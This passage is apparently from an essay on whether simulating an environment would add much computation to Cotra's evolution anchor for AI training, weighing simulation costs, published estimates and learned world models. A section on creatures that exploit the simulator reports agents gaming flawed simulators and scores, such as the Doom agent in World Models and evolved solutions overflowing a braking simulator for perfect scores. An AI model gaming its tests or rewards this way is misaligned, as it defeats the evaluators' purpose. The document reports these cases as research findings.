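All of these run at about 15 to 750 steps per second, although the hardware ranges from one graphics card to most of a supercomputer. A world's speed relative to real time therefore depends heavily on how much time each step covers. The simulated atmosphere moves forward 10 seconds per step, so it runs 146 times faster than the real one. The simulated robot arm moves forward a hundredth of a second per step, so each copy runs slightly slower than a real arm, and the 131,072 copies together produce over 100,000 seconds of experience every second. Each copy would run faster if there were fewer of them.

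### Memory, communication and waiting

Counting operations can understate the hardware a simulated world needs. At 100 operations per cell, the fluid simulator would use only about 1% of the A100's advertised speed. The true number of operations may be several times higher, but most of the chip's capacity would still go unused. *GPU-based compressible lattice Boltzmann simulations on non-uniform grids using standard C++ parallelism* (2025) explains that simple fluid simulators spend most of their time moving data between memory and processor, and the arithmetic adds almost no time. Klocke and colleagues found the same kind of limit in their atmosphere simulation. Large neural networks often use a third or more of a chip's advertised speed, so a FLOP used to simulate the world can require much more hardware than a FLOP used to run brains.

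The world also has to fit in memory. Lauricella and colleagues' method needs about 80 bytes per cell, which is unusually little. The coarse hectare would take 8 gigabytes and fit on one GPU, but the fine one would take 8 terabytes, the memory of 125 of their GPUs, not counting any creatures. Klocke and colleagues needed at least 2,048 chips to fit their simulated planet in memory.

When a world is spread over more chips, the chips must exchange more data, because cells at the edge of one chip's region need data from the next. If one GPU holds a cube of 512 cells on a side, about 1% of the cells lie on its surface. If 512 GPUs share that cube, each can hold a block of 64 cells on a side, and about 9% of the cells lie on the surface of a block. Lauricella and colleagues found that 512 GPUs ran the shared cube only 27 times as fast as one GPU did. When they enlarged the cube along with the number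 of GPUs, the simulation barely slowed down. Klocke and colleagues' simulated planet ran about 4.5 times as fast on ten times as many chips. Adding chips is therefore much more effective for simulating a larger world than for running the same world faster.

When the cells become half as wide, the work grows by a factor of 16 because there are eight times as many cells and twice as many steps. Eight times as many machines can handle the additional cells, but each step needs the result of the one before, so the simulation still takes at least twice as long unless the steps themselves get faster. A single slow component can also limit the speed of the whole simulation. *Isaac Lab* (2025) notes that its speed can depend on one core of an ordinary processor, however powerful the GPU is.

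Saint-Martin and colleagues shortened the wait by splitting a simulation of 124 years of weather into four segments of about 30 years and running them in parallel. Each segment took about two months. At 200 simulated days per day, running the whole period from start to finish would have taken over seven months. They could split it only because they took the sea temperatures from an earlier simulation, so no segment needed time for the ocean to reach the right state.

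That shortcut doesn't work for evolution, because nobody knows which creatures will be alive at the start of the fourth segment until the third has finished. At 200 times real time, simulating a million years would take 5,000 years, however many machines were used. Running many separate populations at once would produce more generations in total, but no single lineage would evolve for longer. It could also change the outcome, as dividing the Harvard beach into smaller ones did.

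## How much computation would a simulated evolution need for its world?

The evolution anchor estimates the total number of operations needed to rerun evolution, regardless of how long the rerun would take. Its estimate of 10^41 FLOP includes only the computation needed to simulate the animals' brains. A rerun would also need computation for everything else, including land, sea and weather, the animals' bodies, and what each animal senses. Nobody knows either amount precisely, but rough arithmetic is enough to compare them.

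### Where 10^41 comes from

Sempere's post, *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's derivation at length. She multiplied the time since the first neurons, the number of animals alive at any moment, and the computation each animal's brain performs per second. Nervous systems probably appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. For the animals she used nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at once. She took the middle figure and assumed 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm:

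10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Larger animals hardly change the result. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and for most of history there were far fewer people. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45 for this anchor, but Cotra's inputs multiply to 10^41.)

These inputs are uncertain. The range for the worm population alone could raise or lower the total tenfold. The assumed rate is about 33 FLOP/s for each of a nematode's 302 neurons, while the figure for people implies about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. If a worm's neurons needed as much computation as ours, the total would be about 3 × 10^43.

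### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of worms. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, which they considered a high guess. That makes 10^24 neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. The answer depends on how much detail each simulated neuron has:

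| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron, in real time | FLOP/s for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1,200,000 | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The top of this table matches the top of their published range, but the bottom doesn't. Their low end is 10^31 FLOP/s, which would allow only a thousandth of an operation per second for each neuron. Their stated inputs give 10^34, so 10^31 looks like a slip. The higher number also fits better with their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not close the gap. They assumed that computers get ten times faster every 6.7 years, so in a century the 10^16 FLOP/s supercomputer of their day would improve to about 10^31, just reaching the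 published low end.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds, so comparing them with Cotra's total requires multiplying by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. The corrected range is then 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and its low end is close to Cotra's 10^41. The agreement is partly luck, because Shulman and Bostrom assumed about 33 times as many neurons as Cotra's worms have, and their least demanding neuron model takes about a thirty-third as much computation as hers.

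Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range for brains. If simulating the environment takes much less computation than that, it is negligible compared with any of these estimates.

### The break-even point

Alexey Guzey, who reviewed Sempere's post, thought that counting only the neurons probably saves orders of magnitude of computation, but that nobody knows in advance how to make the neurons fire correctly without computing the animals' surroundings. We can judge how serious this omission is on Yagudin's scale, which runs from an error within the model's precision to a disaster.

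By Cotra's figures, simulating the brains takes 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so the environment would take as much computation as the brains if each square metre needed 2 × 10^10 FLOP per simulated second.

The simulated hectare gives an idea of what that would pay for. It was a layer 10 metres deep, with 100 operations per cell update and speeds of up to 10 m/s. Covering the whole planet with such a layer would put Yagudin's thresholds at these cell widths:

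| Environment cost compared with neural cost | Yagudin's verdict | FLOP per simulated second, per square metre | Width of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | Within the model's precision | 2 × 10^9 | 4.7 cm |
| Equal | Concerning | 2 × 10^10 | 2.7 cm |
| 10 times | A mistake | 2 × 10^11 | 1.5 cm |
| 10^10 times | A disaster | 2 × 10^20 | 0.08 mm |

Simulating the world with 10 cm cells would add 0.5% to the computation for the brains. With 1 cm cells, the world would take 50 times as much computation as the brains. The smallest eddies in a fresh breeze are about 0.1 mm across, so resolving them across the whole planet would take about five billion times as much computation as the brains, close to Yagudin's disaster.

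A 10-metre layer leaves out most of the sea. Oceans cover about 71% of the planet and average about 3.7 km deep, so filling them with cells of uniform size would multiply the computation by about 260. Even 10 cm cells, which are much too coarse to represent a shrimp, would then take slightly more computation than the brains. It would be sensible to use far larger cells and longer time steps in most deep water, which is slow-moving and nearly empty.

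### Budgets by area, by worm and by large animal

Defenders of the anchor can treat the break-even point as a budget. If they use 4 × 10^24 FLOP per simulated second on the world, the total for brains and world rises by only 40%, which is small for an estimate that may be wrong by orders of magnitude. Each patch of ground 10 metres square then gets nearly 10^12 FLOP/s. One gaming graphics card can easily supply that, and can run quite detailed physics in a space that small. Simulating the whole planet in real time would take five trillion cards, but the brains would need even more hardware.

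Sceptics can reply that wind, water and animals cross between patches, so neighbouring cards have to exchange data at every step. The waiting and data traffic may limit the simulation more than the arithmetic does. Simulating only the patches that contain animals would save a lot of computation, provided that the empty ones are in the right state when an animal enters.

Dividing the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s among 10^21 worms leaves only 4,000 FLOP/s for each one's body, senses and surroundings. Suppose a simulated worm has 20 segments, each updated 100 times a second at 100 operations per update. Its body then takes 2 × 10^5 FLOP/s, 20 times as much as its brain, and the worms' bodies alone take the environment's computation well past what Yagudin would call a mistake.

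Simulating the soil around the worms would take less computation, though the amount depends on the cell size. Spread evenly over Earth's surface, 10^21 worms would come to about two million per square metre. If they live in the top 10 cm of soil, there would be about 50 millimetre cells per worm. Soil changes slowly, so one update per second might be enough, which would take about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, half the break-even figure. But a typical nematode is only about a millimetre long and much thinner, so a single cell would be as long as the animal. Cells of 0.1 mm would take at least 500 times the break-even figure, even with one update per second.

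Worms don't need graphics, so a simulation wouldn't have to give each one its own graphics processor. Doing so, at 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, would take 10^32 FLOP per simulated second and 10^48 in total. Insects do have eyes, however. The 64-by-64-pixel view described in the previous section takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, so giving one to each of 10^19 insects would take 10^26 FLOP/s, ten times as much as all the brains in Cotra's estimate.

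The obvious way to save computation is to leave out the worms and insects, or to replace them with a simple rule for how fast soil and plants recover. If the simulation includes only 10^10 human-sized animals, the computing budget allows 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each, enough for a nearly photorealistic view of its surroundings.

That reply is reasonable, but it changes the comparison. Almost all of the anchor's 10^41 FLOP comes from small animals, so leaving them out of the world means leaving out their brains too. Ten billion large animals is also more than today's human population, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the human population before farming was under ten million. Ten million human brains take 10^22 FLOP/s, while the coarse world with 10 cm cells would take five times as much, 5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

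That sounds bad by Yagudin's test, yet brains and world together would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP per simulated second, less than a hundredth of what the anchor allows. The ratio of environment computation to neural computation is therefore the wrong measure once someone starts removing animals. An upper bound depends on the total, so Sempere's objection succeeds only if a sufficiently detailed world, with whatever brains it contains, would take more than 10^41 FLOP over the whole run.

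### Checking the published estimates

Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of how much computation simulating the environment would take. The estimates differ by more than 30 orders of magnitude, mostly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Published total, FLOP | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | One gaming computer running for 10^16 seconds | 5 × 10^27 | Right, but for one player's surroundings |
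| Atmosphere | One supercomputer running for 10^16 seconds | 4 × 10^29 | About 10^28 |
| Lin | A world like Earth's, plus bodies | None | "Significant" share of the total |
| Erdil | Sunlight converted into computation | 10^45 | 10^43 to 10^46, but not an environment cost |
| Atom by atom | 10^44 atoms at 1 FLOP/s each | 10^60 | About 10^77 with realistic time steps |

The Minecraft figure comes from Sempere, who added up the advertised speeds of the processor and graphics card recommended for the game and got about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Minecraft's world is made of metre-wide blocks that players can dig up and build with, so their actions can have the lasting effects that make an action space interesting. One copy is not enough for a planet of evolving animals, but 10^25 FLOP/s could run 20 trillion copies, one for every 25 square metres of Earth's surface. It is unclear whether metre-wide blocks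 are detailed enough.

The atmosphere figure contains a mistake about time. Ahuja and Schmidt started from a global weather model that ran on Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer with a top speed of about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplied that speed by 10^16 seconds. That is the computation the machine could perform if it ran for the whole of evolutionary history. But the model took only 1,518 seconds to simulate a day, so it ran about 57 times faster than real weather, and it used only 58% of the machine's top speed. The better method starts from the computation for each simulated day, which was about 4 × 10^16 FLOP:

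4 × 10^16 FLOP per day × 3.65 × 10^11 days = 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP

That covers a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt said the true requirement would be lower for both of these reasons, so they knew 4 × 10^29 was an overestimate. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, since both numbers are negligible compared with 10^41. Simulating one second of the whole planet's weather took about as many operations as the Minecraft computer can perform in a second. The model needed so few because its cells were kilometres wide, far too coarse to represent an animal or anything else an animal would need to think about.

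Sempere worried that simulating a whole planet with a complex atmosphere might vastly exceed the power of current supercomputers, and mentioned a 60-petaFLOPS machine built for weather forecasting (6 × 10^16 FLOP/s). The worry is justified for a detailed planet. But if that machine ran at full speed for all 10^16 seconds, it would perform 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the anchor's estimate for brains. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* considers worlds ranging from Minecraft to present-day atmospheric models, and adding any of these would barely change the anchor. The objection would hold only if simulated evolution required a much more detailed world.

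### Sunlight and atoms

Ege Erdil tried to avoid the question of detail by asking how much computation Earth's energy supply could have powered. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least a certain amount of energy, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough for 10^47 erasures. As Ahuja and Schmidt report the calculation, Erdil then reduced this number in four steps:

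- Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3, which removes a factor of 100.
- One FLOP probably corresponds to between 100 and 1,000 erasures.
- Physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the theoretical minimum.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes into anything relevant to evolution.

Together these reduce the total by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36 a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

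Ahuja and Schmidt thought even this was too high. They replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human brain, and then of the whole body, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Efficiency alone doesn't seem enough to lower the estimate that far. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and at that rate a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Their much lower figures must depend on some other reduction, presumably for sunlight that never powers a nervous system. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft that might not be fully fact-checked, so these bounds shouldn't carry much weight.

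The larger problem is that none of these numbers is an estimate of the computation needed to simulate an environment, although Ahuja and Schmidt list Erdil's 10^45 as one. Erdil's figure is an upper limit on how much information processing could have happened on Earth, and they agree that it is well above the total for all neural activity. They also point out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so a machine might need more computation than this limit to simulate Earth.

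A glass of water can stand on a table at room temperature for a year without using any energy, but a program that simulates it atom by atom has to compute how each atom moves. The glass holds about 2.5 × 10^25 atoms, and the program has to use time steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. At 100 operations per atom per step, simulating one second of still water takes 2.5 × 10^42 FLOP, 25 times the entire evolution anchor.

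A simulation can also need less energy than the natural process it represents. If all that matters to a simulated animal is whether the glass is full, one stored number is enough. The energy that nature uses therefore sets neither a maximum nor a minimum for the computation needed to simulate it. The argument from energy is stronger for brains, because a simulated brain only has to process the same information as the original, not reproduce the movements of its molecules.

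Taking the opposite approach, meanderingmoose counted atoms. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each contain 10^38 atoms, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment makes 10^44. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. (The original post has 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error.)

An atom-by-atom simulation would take far more than 10^60 FLOP. With the same steps and operations as for the glass of water, each atom takes 10^17 FLOP per simulated second, which raises the total to 10^77. The factor of a million is also arbitrary. The resulting 10^44 atoms are roughly enough for the atmosphere, and the oceans contain about a thousand times more. But nobody has given a reason to think that evolving intelligence requires tracking atoms. Shulman and Bostrom expected that demanding complete physical accuracy would make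 the computation utterly infeasible, but thought such extreme pessimism was unlikely to be well founded. The figure is useful mainly as a warning that "simulate everything" sets no fixed level of detail, because someone can always ask for smaller parts.

Data-centre GPUs perform very roughly 10^12 low-precision operations per joule, so the 10^41 FLOP for the neural computation alone would take 10^29 joules, about 25,000 years of Erdil's figure for the energy Earth receives. The coarse world with 10 cm cells would add about 125 years, if the chips ran physics as efficiently as they run neural networks. A rerun on present hardware is infeasible even without simulating the world, so the objection can only be about how long the bound stays out of reach.

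### The assumption that moves the total most

Most of the choices in these estimates change the environment cost by a few orders of magnitude at most. Starting from the coarse planet with 10 cm cells, the effects are:

| Assumption | Change | Effect on environment cost |
|---|---|---|
| Width of cells | From 10 cm to 1 mm | × 10^8 |
| Depth | From a 10-metre layer to the full depth of the oceans | × 260 |
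| Operations per cell update | From 100 to 10,000 | × 100 |
| Fastest thing simulated | From a running animal to sound | × 34 |
| Length of history | From 600 million years to a billion | × 1.7 |
| Area | From the whole surface to land only | ÷ 3.4 |

Cell width matters most, because smaller cells are more numerous and also need shorter time steps. Simulating just a 10-metre layer of a planet with 1 mm cells would take 5 × 10^46 FLOP over evolutionary history. With 0.1 mm cells, the total would be 5 × 10^50. A tenfold error in the necessary detail therefore changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, much more than a tenfold error in the size of the world would.

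Having to repeat the run would multiply the computation for the brains and the world equally. Erdil allowed enough extra computation for up to a million attempts, in case evolution on Earth was lucky. That could raise the anchor to 10^47 without changing the break-even point for each run.

Ahuja and Schmidt set out to extend Sempere's estimate and spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life. One idea was to include as much detail as humans, or the ancestor with the sharpest senses, could detect. People with good eyesight can make out details of about 0.1 mm close up, and simulating the whole environment at that resolution would take billions of times as much computation as simulating the neurons. This standard would also leave out microbes, which our ancestors couldn't see but which affected their evolution through disease and by changing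 the air and soil.

They gave up, partly because they thought the question undermined the purpose of the anchor. Cotra's estimate appeals to people because it starts from historical facts about how many animals lived and how much computation their brains did. Fossils and genomes don't show how detailed the environment had to be, so the cell width has to come from a theory of what makes intelligence evolve. Under the assumptions used for the hectare, the anchor holds if cells about 3 cm wide are fine enough for the places where animals live, but it is too low by a factor of about 50 if the whole surface needs 1 cm cells.

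## How far can the simulated world be simplified?

Whether 3 cm cells are fine enough depends on what a world needs to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expect a designed environment to do better than a copy of nature, because natural selection worked on reflexes, eyesight and the contest between immune systems and parasites as well as intelligence. An environment that rewarded abstract reasoning could skip most of that and might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation, though they knew of no good way to narrow that range. They also imagine a sceptic who thinks that abstract worlds can't produce general intelligence, so a virtual world would have to closely resemble the one our ancestors lived in.

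Some AI programs, such as theorem-provers, already work in very abstract worlds made only of mathematical symbols. A sceptic can answer that these programs are good at only one thing.

### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo framed this disagreement as two hypotheses. The easy paths hypothesis is that many environments lead learning systems to general intelligence, and the hard paths hypothesis is that few do, even among complex environments that contain many tasks. An environment can fail to produce general intelligence because narrow skills work almost as well there. It can also fail when general intelligence would be a large advantage but small steps towards it don't help, so learning systems develop specialised skills instead.

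Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Researchers once expected that playing chess well would take something like general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. Programs reached expert level or better at all three without learning much that was useful elsewhere.

One reply was that a shortage of environments wasn't holding AI back. The obstacle to mastering Go had not been the lack of a good simulator, and agents still struggled with some existing Atari games. Ngo answered that this doesn't show whether a different environment would lead to general intelligence sooner. If researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation, it isn't obvious that they would know what to train on.

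The games are good evidence about fixed tasks but weaker evidence about worlds where goals and rules keep changing. DeepMind's AdA agent could handle many new tasks but could not find a new use for an object. In 2020, Ngo already counted the breadth of the language model GPT-3 as a reason to worry less about the training environment.

Elephants came up in the discussion of Ngo's argument as a species that did not reach human-level intelligence, even though they are long-lived, social and large-brained, can handle objects, and had surroundings not very different from our ancestors'. Ngo replied that this alone tells us little, because if elephants had reached that level first, they would be asking why primates hadn't. The stronger claim is that elephants wouldn't have reached it even with much more time.

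To test that intuition, Ngo imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as humans have, with no extra weight or energy use, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years in its present body. Ngo expected most species to become better at what they already do but never discover scientific laws, because some are too solitary for language to be useful and others can't use complicated tools. This is only a guess, and Ngo pointed out that it is also subject to selection effects, because other animals share much of our ancestry.

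Hard paths would not necessarily make a world computationally demanding. Ngo's list of things that may have helped our ancestors includes large groups, long childhoods, teaching, cooked meat and dexterous fingers. A programmer could add a long childhood by changing one number. The difficulty would be knowing which features to include, so hard paths might mean many failed attempts at designing a world, each requiring fairly little computation. Fingers are an exception, because simulating contact between solid objects takes a lot of computation. Ngo expected flexible handling of objects to be very hard to simulate, and thought even the best video games were far from achieving it.

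### Smaller worlds and detail on demand

Engineers could avoid simulating an environment altogether by putting evolving minds in robots that act in the real world. But robots operate in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important steps of evolution this way might take millions of years.

Simulating less of the planet is a more practical way to reduce computation. With 1 cm cells, simulating the whole surface takes about 50 times as much computation as the brains in Cotra's estimate. A region of a million square kilometres, about the size of Egypt, takes a five-hundredth of that, or a tenth as much as the brains. Cotra thought natural populations were probably much larger than evolving intelligence required, since their size depended on food supplies rather than on any effort to save computation. But small populations die out more easily, as they did on the Harvard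 beach. A small world also has less room for separate lineages, so one successful species could fill it and leave no isolated continent where something else might evolve.

Video games save computation by showing detail only where a player is looking. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, an essay on testing AI agents in simulated societies, proposes taking this much further, toward a simulator whose computation grows with the number of observers but hardly at all with the world's complexity.

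Simulating fine detail only near animals could greatly reduce the computation needed. If a simulator used 1 cm cells only in a 10-metre square around each of ten million human-sized animals, those squares would take 10^21 FLOP per simulated second. That is a tenth of what the animals' brains would take and 1/500,000 of what the whole planet would take at the same level of detail.

The world still has to be consistent. An animal that returns to a valley should find the same valley, and two animals looking at a hill should see the same hill. A program can regenerate untouched land exactly from a fixed rule, so it only has to store what animals have changed. If each of the ten million animals makes one lasting change a minute, and a change takes 100 bytes to record, the records grow by about 500 terabytes per simulated year. The simulator would have to gradually erase most changes. Programmers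 would then decide which kinds of digging and building can accumulate over generations, and a bad decision could remove much of the benefit of intelligence.

Simulated animals may also evolve to exploit the boundary between detailed and rough simulation. For example, if predators stop moving when no prey can see them, prey may evolve to shut their eyes.

### Tests in place of hazards

In nature, a slightly cleverer animal may still die of an infection, so intelligence has only a weak effect on which animals reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom suggest replacing natural hazards with intelligence tests that gradually get harder. These tests could also help lineages get past points where evolution would otherwise get stuck.

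A rare variant that reasons better than the others and leaves 1% more offspring takes about 930 generations to grow from one in 10,000 of the population to half of it. If a test of reasoning raises that advantage to 50%, the same growth takes about 23 generations.

But selection favours whatever passes the test. Hahm, in *Designing Naturalistic Simulations for Evolving AGI Species* (2022), warns that a single score invites "hacky solutions", and that species lose generality as they evolve to maximise it. There is also no agreed measure of intelligence to use as the score. Hahm would drop the score and let creatures reproduce whenever they can gather enough material to build offspring. That removes one kind of shortcut but gives up most of the gain in speed. It also selects for breeding, which bacteria do very well, rather than for reasoning. Using many varied tests that keep changing would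 be a reasonable compromise, though someone would have to keep designing new ones.

Testing ability directly would also save computation, because nobody would have to simulate whole lives. Replacing a 30-year life (about 11,000 days) with a one-day exam would reduce the computation for both brain and world about 11,000-fold. This works for inborn abilities, but a creature that depends on learning needs something to learn from before the exam, so an exam without a childhood would favour instinct. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a fair test would probably have to include brain development and learning. With a 15-year childhood before the exam, the test would save only about half the computation.

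A designer can also save compute by replacing detailed physics with simple rules. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* argues that exact physics hardly matters, because intelligent agents learn whatever physics they find. It suggests replacing technology with magic. Agents could discover spells and work out how to combine them, which would reward experiment much as chemistry does, without simulating molecules. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model. As in the meadow, the agents can run out of things to discover if a person has written the list of spells.

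### Other agents as a cheap source of complexity

As in Bedau's grid, other creatures can create new problems that nobody has to program. If each member of a group of 50 has a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s, every member lives among 49 others whose behaviour takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s to produce. This makes the environment very complicated without adding to the compute already counted for simulating brains.

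This is probably the best reason to expect the environment cost to stay modest.

However, competition between agents doesn't have to favour intelligence. Strategies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the success of paper favours scissors. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, too much competition left individuals with hardly any brain. Agents also need things they can use to compete, and OpenAI's hide-and-seek players probably ran out of new uses for their boxes and ramps. Agents with nothing to build, hide or trade have fewer opportunities to outwit each other.

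Language poses an additional problem, because a new signal is useless until another agent understands it, and the ability to understand it is useless until an agent sends it. A simulated evolution that started without language would have to overcome this problem, perhaps by luck. Interacting agents are also harder to divide among many computers, since each agent's next step may depend on what the others have just done.

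### Learned world models

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will sense next, given what it has sensed and done so far. It learns from recordings, so it can simulate a ski slope without anyone programming the physics of snow.

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that turns a written description into a scene a user can move through. The model produces 24 frames a second, and the user can change the weather or add a character by typing. DeepMind also had an AI agent called SIMA pursue goals in these scenes. Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not its goals, and predicted the results of those actions.

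Scenes generated by models such as Genie 3 don't stay consistent for long, because each frame builds on earlier ones and small errors accumulate. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* (2025) reports that the previous model, Genie 2, had a limit of 60 seconds and often went wrong much sooner. Genie 3 stays largely consistent for several minutes, and its memory of what it has shown goes back about a minute.

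Genie 4, released in October 2026, looks more realistic and has sound, but it hasn't extended that limit. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts it at around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects and details can drift, especially after several changes to the scene. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, cites a report of up to two minutes, twice as long as the trial version of Genie 3. It adds that a language model now plans events in the background, so that a kitchen fire leads to smoke and then to sprinklers. Google announced on 18 November that eligible subscribers could use the model (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

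If a creature buries a berry in autumn, the berry must still be there in winter, which is impossible in a scene that lasts a minute or two. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list a limited range of actions and difficulty with several independent agents among Genie 3's weaknesses, and Google DeepMind still lists the difficulty with several agents for Genie 4. These models are therefore best at simulating appearance, which probably matters least for evolving intelligence, and worst at simulating lasting effects and other agents. A hybrid might do better, with ordinary software tracking every berry and a neural network generating only what each creature sees.

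The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learn from an imperfect model of their world. The first three versions compress what the agent sees into a short list of numbers and predict the next list, which takes much less computation than generating an image. The agent practises on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, starting from situations it has actually met, so errors have little time to build up. In 2023 the third version became the first program to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. But it had to play the real game to gather experience, so its learned model did not replace the hand-written world.

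Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised entirely inside its own model of the game. It found diamonds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. The model runs in real time on one data-centre GPU, which can perform up to about 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 2,000 times the speed of the gaming computer in Sempere's estimate for Minecraft itself, and about what Cotra assumed for a human brain. If each of ten billion human-sized animals had a model like this, the models would use up to 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, as much as all the brains in the evolution anchor.

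Learned models therefore take much more computation than a simple game. They may take less than very fine physics, but at 10^15 FLOP/s the hectare's simulator could already cover 1,000 square metres with 1 cm cells that every creature there could share. A learned model also needs recordings from another world, and its predictions are likely to be poor for creatures that behave unlike anything in those recordings.

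### Creatures that exploit the simulator

Training an agent inside a learned model also rewards it for finding the model's mistakes. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned version of the video game Doom. The agent found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting properly. When the model's predictions were least random, the agent survived an average of about 2,090 steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game. Making the predictions more random made the flaws harder to exploit. At the best level of randomness, the agent survived an average of about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the real game.

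Hand-written simulators have the same problem. Hahm describes how Karl Sims evolved the bodies and neural circuits of virtual creatures in the early 1990s, partly by making them compete physically. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims warned that such creatures would inevitably find any error that gave them energy from nothing, even a rounding error. Selection for speed on land could also produce creatures that just fell over, which Sims had to prevent.

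Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many similar stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, an engineer wanted to evolve a system that would brake landing aircraft gently. Some evolved solutions applied a force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format. The simulator then recorded the force as zero and gave those solutions a perfect score.

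Saving computation makes faults in the simulated physics more likely. If a simulator updates positions every tenth of a second, a creature moving at 20 m/s travels two metres between updates, so it may pass through a wall one metre thick without the simulator detecting a collision. Shorter steps would prevent this but take more computation. A huge population evolving over a long run is also likely to run into faults that a week of testing misses, and any one of them could shape a lineage for millions of generations.

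A fault in the simulation is damaging if it makes intelligence unnecessary, for example by supplying endless energy to any creature that twitches. A wall that fast creatures can pass through is less of a problem, because it works like an odd law of nature, and learning to use it might take some intelligence. Engineers could check that total energy and material stay constant, and stop the run when they don't. That would catch many of the worst faults, but it would miss exploits that leave those totals unchanged, such as prey evolving to shut their eyes.

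### The least detailed world that would work

Nobody knows how far the simulated world could be simplified. Ahuja and Schmidt looked for the least detailed world that would work, but didn't find it. They also spent about five hours trying to estimate from existing simulators how much computation the environment would take. They got stuck because Earth's history would involve far more interactions than any current simulator handles, and they couldn't tell how the computation would grow.

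According to Hahm, thinking creatures can evolve only if they reproduce and their world conserves its materials. The Harvard beach nearly meets these conditions, but its agents evolved little more than a routine for fetching food. Hahm expects worlds without anything like plants to produce only simple agents. That is a plausible guess about what to add, but it leaves open how much would be enough.

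Human-level intelligence evolved on Earth, so one very detailed world was sufficient, but we don't know which of its details mattered. Failures in simpler worlds are hard to interpret, because the cause could be the world, the design of the creatures' brains, a short run or bad luck. If a world produced human-level intelligence in one run out of a thousand, there would be about a 90% chance that a hundred runs would all fail. Testing combinations of features would also take many runs, since ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 possible worlds.

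The simulated world could also be made less detailed but larger. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit in a few lines, yet its patterns can copy themselves and carry out any computation. Some people expect that a large enough random grid would eventually produce intelligent life. Such a grid would be about the simplest world imaginable, but it might need so many squares that simulating it would take more computation than simulating a detailed copy of Earth.

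If an experiment produced general intelligence in a simple world, it would settle part of the question, because the computation it used would be an upper limit on the amount needed. We can learn much less from failures at the present scale, because the longest runs on the Harvard beach lasted two million steps, while the evolution anchor covers 10^16 seconds.

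## Did today's AI need a rich simulated world?

The companies that built today's AI did not rerun evolution, and they used very little computation to simulate environments. Cotra had expected something like this, since all six of her estimates assume that most training computation goes into running the model and very little into running the environment it learns in.

### Cotra's assumption

Her formula for training a neural network is

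training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience.
- H is the number of seconds of experience behind each useful piece of feedback.
- P is the number of parameters. K and α convert P into the number of pieces of feedback the model needs.

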